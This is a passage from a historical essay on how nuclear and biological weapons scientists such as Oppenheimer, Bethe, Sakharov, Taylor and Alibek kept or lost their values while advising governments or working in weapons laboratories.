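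The report is an awkward baseline for Oppenheimer's values, because his position had hardened only days before he signed it. On 21 October he had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He doubted then that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. His worry was that Congress and the military had seized on it as the way to save the country. At the 1954 hearing, the chairman, Gordon Gray, asked him when his strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb had developed. Oppenheimer dated them to his realisation that the United States would probably use whatever weapons it possessed. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the physicist Luis Alvarez testified that Oppenheimer's main reason for opposing the bomb in 1949 was that the Russians would build it if the Americans did. Both reasons depended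 on what he believed governments would do, and those beliefs could change while his concern for the victims stayed the same.

### "Technically sweet"

The programme went badly for a year after Truman's decision. The original design relied on a fission bomb to heat fusion fuel until it burned, and calculations in 1950 indicated that this would not work. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found another approach, radiation implosion, which most experts quickly accepted as feasible. Opponents could no longer hope that the weapon was physically impossible, and they had to assume that Soviet physicists would find the same solution.

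In June 1951 Oppenheimer chaired a two-day meeting in Princeton where the leading weapons scientists discussed the Teller-Ulam design for a hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that everyone left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Fermi, who had called the weapon evil in any light, was among the most active participants. Four days later Dean committed the Commission to a new plant. The first full-scale test followed in November 1952.

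Oppenheimer gave the best-known explanation of this change at his hearing, saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...". He said that people argued about what to do with it only after they had succeeded, as they had with the atomic bomb. He doubted that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by early 1951.

Part of this is a change in belief. By 1954 he thought that the United States probably could not have stopped the Russians from getting the weapon. He said that if the committee had known this in 1949, it would have recommended going ahead at full speed. This is the race argument, and a person can accept it without giving up any of their original values.

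But the remark about sweetness does not fit the reasons the committee gave in 1949. Its members opposed the super because, as Oppenheimer told the hearing, they "did not like the weapon", not because they expected it to fail. A working design should therefore have made their objection more urgent. When Gray asked Oppenheimer whether his concern had grown as the weapon became more practicable, he said the opposite was nearer the truth, because once he saw how to do it, "one had to at least make the thing". He had put off the moral question, as many at Los Alamos had in 1945.

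Oppenheimer's testimony about his enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb calls for some caution. The charges against him included a lack of enthusiasm for the bomb, so he had every reason to stress how keen he had been. Evidence from before the hearing also suggests that his concern survived. In 1952 he chaired a State Department panel on disarmament that explored postponing the first hydrogen bomb test in order to seek an agreement with Moscow. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, sat on the panel and urged the government to postpone the test, without success. On balance, Oppenheimer seems to have changed his beliefs, helped by his excitement in 1951, while continuing to raise objections more quietly.

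Historians interpret these reversals differently. In *In Any Light* (1989), Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein pointed out that several of those who condemned the weapon in 1949 had worked towards it in 1942 and did so again after 1950. Their evidence suggests that the condemnation was the exception, tied to the political and technical circumstances of that year. Others think the condemnation was the scientists' real view, and that they set it aside because of Truman's decision and the Korean War. The letter to Conant supports the first reading of Oppenheimer, but the second fits Hans Bethe better.

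### The price of access

In the summer of 1950, Oppenheimer wondered whether he should go on chairing the committee now that the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed, was a large part of its work. Other physicists advised him not to resign or change his position. Dean and another commissioner, Henry Smyth, protested forcefully when he offered to step down as chairman, so he stayed.

From then on, he testified, the committee dealt with "what to do and how to get on with it", and the moral and political issues of October 1949 "were never again mentioned" in its reports on the programme. Truman had forbidden the members to discuss their reasons with outsiders, but nobody seems to have demanded silence within the committee. The members still raised technical objections, and Oppenheimer was proud that they had kept pressing on the hardest problem while others solved easy ones.

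Insiders drop some of their objections so that governments will keep consulting them, and the moral objections tend to go first. Once a government has decided to build a weapon, an adviser who finds an error in the calculations is useful, but one who says the weapon is evil gives officials nothing to act on, and he becomes a nuisance if he says it at every meeting. An adviser who drops his moral objections can tell himself, truthfully, that he still disagrees and is saving his influence for a question that is still open, like the officials in Thomson's "effectiveness" trap. His silence then makes it hard to tell from the written record whether he has kept his values.

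In December 1953 Lewis Strauss, the Commission's new chairman, told Oppenheimer that he was about to lose his security clearance and suggested that he quietly end his consulting contract instead. Oppenheimer refused, because doing so would have meant accepting that he was unfit to serve. Most of the charges concerned his pre-war association with communists and a false story he told security officers in 1943 to protect a friend, but they also covered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Gray's three-member board found him loyal and discreet but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance.

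Time's *A Matter of Character* reported that the security board's majority complained that Oppenheimer might have "departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgement. They also wanted a scientist's advice to be free of emotional considerations. His accusers even held his silence since 1950 against him, because he had not told other scientists that he no longer opposed the hydrogen bomb programme.

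The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) upheld the result against Oppenheimer by four votes to one. The majority relied on his character and associations, so it is debatable how far his advice cost him his clearance. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, dissented alone. He considered the hydrogen bomb allegations the most important and found that the evidence did not support them "in any way". Even Thomas Murray, a commissioner who voted against Oppenheimer, wrote that a government could command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision.

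Other scientists saw the board's verdict on Oppenheimer as a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954) reports that 282 people at Los Alamos signed a protest in a single day, and that the total reached 492, more than half of the scientific staff. The council of the American Physical Society, whose president was Bethe, warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might "give advice that is politically safe rather than technically valid".

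It is hard to show that this happened. Scientific advisers in the following decades did argue mostly about detection, cost and countermeasures, and rarely about morality, but those were also the subjects that physicists knew better than senators did. Oppenheimer had believed since 1945 that scientists had no special qualification to decide how a bomb should be used, and the committee had dropped its moral objections four years before the hearing. The hearing did show advisers that they could give up moral objections to keep their access to government and still lose it.

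### Bethe's return to the work

Bethe left better evidence of his state of mind than Oppenheimer did, because he stated his objections in public before he acted against them. In October 1949 Teller visited him at Cornell University and asked him to work full time on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe was impressed by Teller's ideas but appalled by the weapon. A conversation with his friend Victor Weisskopf, also a physicist, decided the matter. They agreed that even if their side won a war fought with hydrogen bombs, the world would no longer be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe telephoned Teller to refuse.

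In early 1950 Hans Bethe published an article that called the moral question the most important one about the hydrogen bomb. He agreed with people who argued that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but thought that a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy both. After the Korean War broke out in June, he offered Los Alamos his help.

Bethe gave the 1954 hearing two reasons for joining. One was the war, and the other, which he called his main motive, was the hope of proving that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, since that would protect the United States better than owning one. Both were reasons to join, but they were in tension, because someone alarmed by a war might want the weapon, while Bethe hoped that nobody could ever have it. A lawyer asked whether trying to prove the bomb impossible was not also a necessary part of finding out how to build it. Bethe thought it probably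 was, but added that Teller had managed without trying to prove it impossible.

The discovery of a workable design in 1951 ended Bethe's hope of proving that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. He now believed that if the weapon could be built, the United States should have it first and as soon as possible. He spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos preparing for the test.

Bethe told the hearing that his "inner troubles" had never left him, and that he still felt he might have been wrong to help. The same year, he ended a classified history of the project by calling the hydrogen bomb "a calamity" and repeating that the government should have explored an agreement with Russia first. Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, two physicists who worked with him, quote the passage in Physics Today (2005), along with his later remark that "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

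Bethe's beliefs changed, but there is very little sign that his values drifted. He thought the same about the weapon before, during and after his work on it. In 1949 he thought the world might still avoid hydrogen bombs. By 1951 he thought that either both sides would have them or only the Soviet Union would. He may have reached that conclusion too quickly, but he remained uncomfortable with the weapon even when his discomfort became inconvenient.

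### Teller and York

Teller hardly changed his view, holding for about forty years that more advanced weapons made the United States safer. He had been devoted to the hydrogen bomb since the war. Bethe testified that Teller would not do the work assigned to him at Los Alamos and had to have his own group. In the late 1950s Teller opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1983 he was at the White House seeking support for President Reagan's plan to defend the country against missiles.

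Teller gave up little to keep his access to officials, because he usually wanted what they were already inclined to do. He did lose the friendship of many physicists, who shunned him after he said at the 1954 hearing that he believed Oppenheimer to be loyal but would feel "personally more secure" if public matters rested in other hands. He also seems to have abandoned one principle. In 1945 he had told Leo Szilard that having built the bomb did not entitle scientists to a say in its use, but he then spent much of his life trying to influence nuclear policy. His constancy shows that decades of weapons work need not change a person's aims, though it does not show that he tested his aims harder than Bethe did.

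Herbert York began on Teller's side but later moved away from it. In 1952, when he was about thirty, he became the first director of the Livermore laboratory in California, which the government set up as a second weapons design centre alongside Los Alamos. According to his later books, he worked on the hydrogen bomb because of the Cold War, the technical challenge and the company of famous physicists, not to restrain the arms race. In 1958 he went to the Pentagon to oversee research for all the armed services, where he had to compare weapons programmes instead of promoting one.

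By 1964 York and Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, were writing that both sides faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that the problem had no technical solution. In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. He argued that the United States could have held back and still had time to respond if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. From 1979 to 1981 he led the American delegation in negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which ended without a treaty.

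York seems to have wanted American security throughout his career but changed his beliefs about how to achieve it, although most of the evidence about his early motives comes from books he wrote after changing his mind. He became more critical as he rose, contrary to the expectation that an insider's views always drift towards those of the institution. This may be because each new post depended less on the success of a particular weapon.

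### Sakharov

In 1948 the Soviet authorities assigned Andrei Sakharov, a physicist of twenty-seven, to a group studying thermonuclear weapons. Nobody asked whether he wanted to take part, he recalled in his *Memoirs* (1990), but he threw himself into the work. He believed his country needed the bomb because a balance of power between the two sides would prevent a war. Although he did not choose the field, he had a purpose in it that can be compared with his later conduct.

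At a banquet after a successful test in November 1955, Sakharov offered a toast that their devices would always explode as well as they had that day, but over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, replied with a bawdy joke. Its point was that scientists should build the weapons and let others decide how to use them, and Sakharov took it as a warning.

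In 1958 Sakharov published a paper on the harm done by radioactive carbon from nuclear explosions. He estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would cause about 10,000 deaths and other serious injuries to health over thousands of years. The estimate assumed that no dose of radiation is too small to do harm. In 1961, when Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that tests would resume, Sakharov passed him a note of protest. Khrushchev told him in front of the others to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov still worked on the bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest in history. The following year he tried to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another, and wept when he failed.

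Fallout was a shrewd objection to raise, because officials could agree to end atmospheric tests without giving up parity. Sakharov had not given up parity either, but he had come to see that the tests themselves had victims, and he gave them more weight as their number grew. His younger self might well have approved of that change, which would make it a widening of concern rather than value drift in the sense used here. The 1958 paper shows that he already had this concern while he was still an honoured weapons designer.

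Until 1968, Sakharov had limited himself to objections that his superiors could use. That year, his essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* circulated in typescript and then appeared abroad. It linked the danger of nuclear war to the lack of free debate in the Soviet Union. The authorities removed him from secret work that summer.

Sakharov also provided the most important evidence on whether Oppenheimer's committee could have prevented the hydrogen bomb. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead. The historian David Holloway reached a similar judgement in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, however, thought Truman had missed a chance by never exploring an agreement. Sakharov's testimony does not refute York's argument, which required only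 that the United States could safely wait, even if the Soviet Union went ahead.

### Did the advisers change policy?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best measure of the scientists' influence. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists on both sides had worked for years for a ban.

From 1957 Bethe sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, where he pressed for a study of whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests, and he chaired the group that carried it out. Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics*, recalls that Eisenhower favoured a test ban and liked the idea of having scientists from the rival countries settle the technical basis for monitoring before diplomats negotiated. The experts met in Geneva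 in 1958. Opponents of a ban kept Bethe off the formal delegation, but he went as an adviser and became influential. Sakharov later took up a colleague's suggestion that Moscow revive the idea of a ban that excluded underground tests, and he urged it on the Soviet minister in charge of nuclear weapons.

The Americans in Geneva had wanted to ban all tests above a few kilotons, including underground ones. Teller and his associates found that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Bethe was sceptical, but after doing his own analysis he admitted that they were right in principle, which helped to defeat his own proposal. The treaty that the three governments signed did not ban underground tests, so it hardly needed the detection system that the experts had spent years discussing. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout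 probably did at least as much as the experts to produce the treaty.

Critics argue that scientists who advise governments lend their good names to decisions that would have been made anyway. The history of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty partly supports this view. Kennedy won over the military by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. With the fallout gone, most of the public lost interest. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, concede in Physics Today that the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

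The treaty did, however, serve Sakharov's purpose, since the three governments stopped adding to the toll he had calculated, though it largely failed to achieve Bethe's. The advisers had helped to obtain the part of their aim that restricted the weapons programmes least, which is about what one would expect if advisers must compromise to keep their access. That was still a substantial result, and nobody can show that the treaty would have come as soon without them.

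Bethe seems to have had more effect on missile defence after he took his case outside the government. The president's scientific advisers had warned that an enemy could defeat such a system cheaply with decoys and extra missiles, but in 1967 President Johnson yielded to political pressure and approved one. Bethe and Garwin then published their analysis in *Scientific American*, which became the basic document of the campaign against the system. Both men testified to Congress, and in 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Bethe had authority because of what he had learned as an insider, and his university post gave him an income that let him argue in public.

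### The appeal of 1995

In 1995, at 88, Bethe asked scientists to refuse weapons work, though he had decided against refusing it himself in 1950. In his *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, he called on "all scientists in all countries" to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. He wrote that governments might or might not agree to stop, but individuals could still influence them "by withholding their skills".

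York and Seaborg signed the appeal, as did Robert Wilson, who had regretted staying at Los Alamos in 1945. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), observers said that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of one another. In a 1997 letter to President Clinton, Bethe said he would not fund even "creative thought" aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapon.

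He did not regret everything. He still believed that the bombing of Hiroshima had saved Japanese as well as American lives. He also may not have changed his mind about his work after the discovery of 1951, when he had wanted the United States to have the hydrogen bomb first. By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the argument for racing it had lost most of its force for him. Many of the people he appealed to still worked in the laboratories built for the arms race.

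## The Cold War weapons laboratories as workplaces

Most of the scientists Bethe appealed to in 1995 had never advised a president or signed a famous petition. In the late 1980s Livermore and Los Alamos each had about 8,000 employees and a budget of nearly a billion dollars a year, according to *At Peace With the Bomb*, a 1989 article by DeWitt, a physicist who had joined Livermore in 1957. Hardly any of these people left the kind of papers biographers use. The best evidence about them comes from an anti-nuclear activist who moved to one of the laboratory towns.

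### Gusterson's fieldwork

In the early 1980s Hugh Gusterson worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze campaign, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. The campaign sent him to a high school to debate Thomas Ramos, a weapons designer from Livermore. Gusterson told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he was shocked by how much he liked Ramos. He had a place at Stanford to study African anthropology, but he changed his plans and moved to Livermore in 1987. He spent two and a half years on fieldwork for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

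Anthropologists normally watch people at work, but Gusterson had no security clearance and could go no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria, so he collected life stories instead. The first came from a designer who had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help the struggle against communism. He talked for three hours and rang the next day with the names of five colleagues, who suggested others. Gusterson also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church, drank in the bars and played in the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues.

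Friends tend to recommend friends, and Gusterson heard people's reasons for joining only after they had become weapons scientists. But he got to know many of them well, and he let them respond. Yee (1998) notes in a review, *Nuclear Rites*, that the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of its subjects.

In a later public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson said that more of the weapons scientists he met were liberals than conservatives, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. In a 2008 interview with Caldicott (2012), he spoke only of an interesting mixture. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. Between 70 and 75 per cent of the people he interviewed (his accounts differ) were active Christians, mostly Catholics, Methodists and members of other mainstream churches.

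One man had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and finished his degree when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, while nuclear weapons would save lives by helping to deter attacks. Others told Gusterson much the same, contrasting nuclear weapons with napalm and land mines. By this account, the man kept his objection to killing and acted on a belief about which weapons kill. He had to hold that belief very firmly, since a single use of the weapon would refute it. But nobody recorded what he thought before he needed the job, so he may have worked out the argument afterwards.

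Few of the people Gusterson met had gone to Livermore to make nuclear weapons safer, so most of them were not insiders in the sense used here. Their experience is still relevant because an insider who joins a weapons laboratory goes through the same recruitment, training and daily routine as everyone else.

### How a physicist became a weapons scientist

When Gusterson asked people why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers, and seldom began with politics. Better Read's *Nuclear Rites* quotes a young designer from the book, Richard, who said that a physics graduate could find almost no work outside the military-industrial complex. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, thought that most employees had come, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good. LASG, a disarmament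 group in New Mexico, has reproduced his remark from Gusterson's book. A professor who had trained several weapons scientists said that his kinder, gentler students went to the laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors. People clearly selected themselves into the work, but it seems they did so more by temperament and the working life they wanted than by their opinion of the bomb.

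The new employee then needed a security clearance. Extracts from Debra Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990) in LASG's *Working with Secrets* describe the rules. Rosenthal, a political scientist, interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, an engineering laboratory in Albuquerque. Clearance usually came within six months of hiring, after an investigation. After that, closing a safe but leaving the dial on the last number of the combination counted as an infraction, and three infractions at Sandia meant dismissal. One man complained that he had to take his papers with him to the bathroom.

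Gusterson thought that these rules, besides protecting secrets, marked the scientists as a privileged group, encouraged loyalty to it, and accustomed them to watching their own behaviour. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a critical review of his book, gives the example of scientists who avoided peace activists' meetings because going might look suspicious. Gusterson also found that people applied the rules unevenly and differed a good deal in how seriously they took them.

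Scientists could not discuss their classified work with their families. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Others called themselves "science widows" because in the months before a test their husbands were absorbed in something they could not talk about. Spouses who did not know what the work was could hardly question it. Secrecy also made it harder to leave the laboratories. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and their university colleagues gradually lost track of them. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* quotes Gusterson as saying that they had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense". Scientists with growing doubts might therefore stay for reasons unrelated to whether they agreed with the work.

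Newcomers also learned to talk like their colleagues. They called the object that went down the test shaft a "device", never a bomb, and described people it might burn as "carbonized". These technical terms kept injuries out of the conversation, much as they had among the officials Thomson described. Images of birth were also common, and when Gusterson asked why, the scientists answered, reasonably enough, that people describe any creative process that way. Sharing jokes was part of belonging, and the scientists joked about both themselves and Gusterson. When he gave a talk on his research, a hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a rattle inside a goat's head every time he made a point. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, another man put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food".

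The last step was to test a bomb of one's own design. Young designers served an apprenticeship and competed for places on the test schedule, and review committees accepted few of their ideas. Those who succeeded might prepare for eighteen months. Towards the end they worked seventy or eighty hours a week, and some slept on cots in their offices. By the 1980s the explosions took place underground, so a designer saw only needles flickering on instruments and, a few hours later, a crater in the Nevada desert. Even so, Gusterson noticed that people became intense when they talked about tests. He interpreted the tests as rites of passage. He suggested that when a bomb exploded as its designer had predicted, the designer felt in control of it and extended that confidence to the whole system of deterrence. He also allowed for a simpler explanation, that scientists like doing experiments.

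### Did the laboratory change what they felt?

Gusterson's central claim is that life at the laboratory changed its employees' opinions and vocabulary and also "their fears, their joys, and their excitements", so that they came to feel at ease with weapons that frightened other people.

Gusterson's own experience is some of the best evidence for this. He arrived afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about nuclear war. Over the years, he told Dreifus, he came to share the scientists' ease with the bomb, and the dreams stopped. He had no clearance, no device to test and no salary from the laboratory, so spending time with people who were not afraid may have been enough to change how he felt. But the Cold War ended in those same years, and many people with no connection to Livermore probably stopped dreaming about nuclear war too.

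Gusterson's judgement changed much less than his feelings. In the passage MIT News quotes from his book, "important and honorable" describes how his opponent in the school debate saw weapons work, although the article presents this as Gusterson's own current view. During his research, a warhead designer flatly denied that the United States had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work towards ending the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he went home, photocopied the treaty and posted it to him. He ended his later talk by asking the audience whether they shared the scientists' faith that the missiles would always stay in their silos. So a person can stop dreading a weapon and still oppose it. Losing that dread may still matter, because dread keeps people's attention on a danger. Before he went to Livermore, Gusterson thought about the arms race whenever his mind was at rest.

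If nuclear tests served as initiation rites for weapons scientists, they did not always work. Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched explosions above ground. One called the result interesting and spectacular. Another found it stunning but also had a heavy feeling, and his misgivings about the work continued. The third crouched in terror, wet himself, and eventually stopped working on weapons.

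Rosenthal gave a simpler explanation of the scientists' calm. She found that people at Los Alamos and Sandia never discussed the ethics of their work, and that those who had to defend it fell back on platitudes about being the good guys. Many saw themselves as working on a tiny, technically interesting part of a larger project, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *At the Heart of the Bomb*. One physicist, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, told her that stars and bombs are a lot alike, "but you don't get to design a star". If Rosenthal is right, the laboratories had few moral feelings to reshape, because most people there had never asked themselves whether the work was right.

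Gusterson's interviews suggest that people at the laboratories thought about the ethics of their work even when they said nothing about it. He asked everyone whether they had considered the ethics of the job, and they repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues did not. They had no occasion to discuss it at work, so each took the others' silence for indifference. This would discourage an insider with doubts, who would expect to find no allies.

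Some people had reservations before they started. LASG's *Personal Ambivalence* reproduces Rosenthal's account of a woman engineer at Los Alamos who overcame her reservations with a version of the race argument. She said the Russians and the Chinese were going "full tilt" without her Christian ethics, so people like her had better be good at the work.

Most of the scientists thought they were calm because they were right. DeWitt's colleagues told him, "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used", and most thought that was enough to justify their careers. No country had used one since 1945. One man told Gusterson he was proud to have saved millions of lives by helping to prevent a third world war. Nobody can prove that he was right, but presidents and many ordinary voters believed the same without having worked in a weapons laboratory. Ramos seems never to have wavered, and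 a person who arrives with that belief and keeps it has not drifted. When Zierler (2021) interviewed him for *Thomas Ramos*, more than thirty years after the school debate, he was still at Livermore, writing a history that presented its early designs as necessary to deter the Soviet Union.

A reviewer in MIT Technology Review complained that Gusterson declined to say whether the scientists or the protesters were right. Whether the scientists kept their values depends more on whether they would have noticed if the reasons for their work had stopped being true than on which side was right.

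The laboratories' record on testing is not encouraging. Throughout the 1980s they insisted that they could not be sure of ageing weapons without exploding some. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at Livermore who disagreed in public. Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study) describes a meeting in May 1993 at which the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had the laboratory directors debate Kidder and two other physicists. On the second afternoon, one director volunteered that the laboratories could manage without tests if they had the same resources as before. Within a decade, the consensus among Livermore's staff had reversed. New lasers and computers gave them real grounds for confidence, so the change of belief may have been sound, but it was also very convenient for them.

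Staff could object and stay, as DeWitt did. In the mid-1970s he concluded that the weapons establishment had an interest in keeping the arms race going, and he began to say so in public while still working at Livermore. This did little to help his career. He also wrote that only people who shared the senior managers' view of the Soviet Union as a permanent threat were promoted to high positions. If so, the leadership could stay hawkish without anyone changing their mind, even while many of the staff were liberals.

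### Theodore Taylor

Theodore Taylor came closer to value drift than any other physicist who worked on the bomb. He later said that on the day he heard about Hiroshima, he wrote home that he would never have anything to do with nuclear weapons. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley, he and two friends proposed that nuclear physicists worldwide strike until governments had arranged to abolish the bomb. They got the proposal to Oppenheimer, who told them to burn it in case people took them for communists. Then, with a baby on the way, Taylor failed an exam he needed for his doctorate. In 1949 he took a job at Los Alamos for nearly four times his pay, without asking whether it involved weapons.

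Within weeks, Theodore Taylor was absorbed in the work. He designed the smallest and the largest fission bombs of their time, according to the New York Times' *Theodore Taylor, a Designer of A-Bombs Who Turned Against Them* (2004). In *Ted Taylor's Interview*, conducted by the historian Richard Rhodes in 1992, he said that none of his colleagues had treated the work as a dirty job that somebody had to do. It was exciting, and famous physicists took an interest in his ideas. When his second daughter was born in Los Alamos in November 1950, he was in Washington, drawing circles on an image of Moscow to see how much one of his bombs would destroy, and he hated himself for missing the birth.

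Taylor's mother asked him in a letter why he was working on something meant to kill as many people as possible. He replied that the weapons designers on both sides were the world's peacemakers, because they were making war impossible. No one else made him use this argument, since everyone from the president to his colleagues approved of his work. His wife protested angrily once, and after that the subject became what he called a family skeleton in the closet. Taylor came to believe in deterrence after he took the job and used that belief to answer an objection to it, whereas Bethe made his arguments before he returned to weapons work.

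Taylor later thought that he had had doubts all along but that the thrill had suppressed them. Even if he was right, they barely influenced him for some fifteen years, which he would hardly have endorsed when he made the vow as a young man. The main reason for caution is that nearly all of this comes from Taylor himself, after he had turned against the weapons and had reason to make his earlier self look bad.

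Theodore Taylor turned against nuclear weapons while working at the Pentagon, where he had gone in 1964 to run research on the effects of nuclear explosions. Over a few weeks in late 1965, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, he went "from 'Yes' on bombs to 'No' on bombs", as he told Rhodes. He had learned how many nuclear weapons the United States had and in how many countries it kept them, and he had heard officials tell Congress things they knew to be untrue. Like Herbert York, he became critical once his job was to look at all the weapons together. He moved to Vienna with his wife and five children to work on preventing the theft of nuclear material, with only 130 days of paid consulting arranged. By 1992 he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before 2000 and was arguing with Bethe, and even with Rotblat, who was not quite ready to give up every kind of deterrent.

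Taylor's explanation for his years at Los Alamos differs from Gusterson's. Taylor had loved making explosions as a boy and came to regard the attraction as an addiction that he was born with and could control only by abstaining completely. He thought Los Alamos had given him the means to indulge an attraction he already had, along with colleagues who applauded.

### Biologists who made weapons

Biological weapons programmes recruited people who had trained to prevent disease. Like the physicists, they worked in secret and justified their work by pointing to a rival's efforts. But hardly anyone argued that biological weapons kept the peace, a justification the physicists had for nuclear weapons.

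The American programme began during the Second World War at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Its scientific director, Ira Baldwin, brought in faculty colleagues and students from the University of Wisconsin, HistoryNet reports, so some newcomers already knew and trusted some of their co-workers. Theodor Rosebury, from Columbia University, led a research project at the camp. According to Time's *Germs for World War III?*, his team worked in secret for 22 months, and he was back in his old job at Columbia by the time its results were published.

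Rosebury then wrote *Peace or Pestilence* (1949) for general readers, about biological warfare "and how to avoid it". In a 1963 essay on medical ethics, he recalled that the scientists at Detrick had settled the ethical question in the same way as equally good men at Los Alamos. He seems to have regarded the work at Detrick as an emergency measure. He stopped when the emergency ended, and he had a university post to go back to.

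Other biologists kept their ties to the army for decades. Vogel's dissertation on military secrecy and American microbiologists examines scientists who advised the army privately and also helped to discipline dissent in their profession. This kind of pressure can affect people who have never held a security clearance.

Secrecy was much tighter in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of its institutes in Leningrad. Ken Alibek, a military physician from Kazakhstan then named Kanatzhan Alibekov, joined Biopreparat in 1975 and rose to be its deputy head.

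In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that a security officer told him at the start that a treaty prohibited the work, but that the Americans had also signed it and were cheating. Alibek believed him. No employee could check this version of the race argument, and it allowed a doctor to think of himself as defending his country.

Pasechnik was the first to leave, defecting to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. He revealed a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. He recorded less about his reasons than Alibek did, but by most accounts he was drawn in by the offer of his own generously funded institute and later horrified by its purpose.

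His disclosures led Britain and the United States to press Moscow for inspections, and in December 1991 Alibek joined a return visit to American sites. He found old facilities that the Americans had abandoned or converted, and concluded that they had no offensive programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report with the opposite conclusion. He resigned within weeks and left for the United States later in 1992.

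Like Rotblat, Alibek left after learning that the enemy was not building the weapon. This took about seventeen years because he had no earlier way to find out. His case is less clear than Rotblat's because the Soviet Union broke up that same month, leaving him, a Kazakh officer in a Russian programme, with an uncertain future. He also published his memoir in the United States after starting a new career there in biological defence.

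### Meselson and the end of the American programme

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's new arms control agency. He began with nuclear weapons but soon asked to work on chemical and biological ones instead. When he visited Detrick, an officer told him that biological weapons would be far cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to develop them, because a rich country that already had a nuclear arsenal would gain nothing by showing poorer ones how to kill on the same scale at little cost.

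An official could accept this argument without thinking that biological weapons were evil. *Preventing CBW*, a pair of essays on chemical and biological warfare by John Humphrey and Matthew Meselson, starts from a similar position. In the first essay, Humphrey proposed looking at the danger from the point of view of people whose job is to prepare for wars.

In 1967 Meselson and other scientists sent President Johnson a petition with about 5,000 signatures asking for a review of policy on these weapons. It had little visible effect. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on the subject. Nixon ordered a review, and in November 1969 he renounced biological weapons and ended the offensive programme.

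Harvard paid Meselson's salary, so officials who disliked his advice could take away only his consultancy, whereas DeWitt was criticising the laboratory that employed him. Meselson's independence cannot be the whole explanation, because Oppenheimer also had a secure outside post, as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and still lost his argument and his clearance.

His goal was also narrow. He asked the government to give up one kind of weapon, which many officers already considered slow and unreliable, and he did not challenge nuclear deterrence. Oppenheimer's committee had asked the government to forgo the most powerful weapon anyone had imagined. Because Meselson could argue in terms of American interests, he had to compromise little to gain access.

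The government's receptiveness probably mattered most. In 1967 Meselson had the same job at Harvard and much the same argument, but Johnson did not act. By 1969 an accident at an army test site in Utah had killed thousands of sheep, members of Congress were asking questions, and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a review. Nixon, under attack over Vietnam, could make a popular gesture while giving up little of military value. He kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using there, although Meselson objected to those as well.

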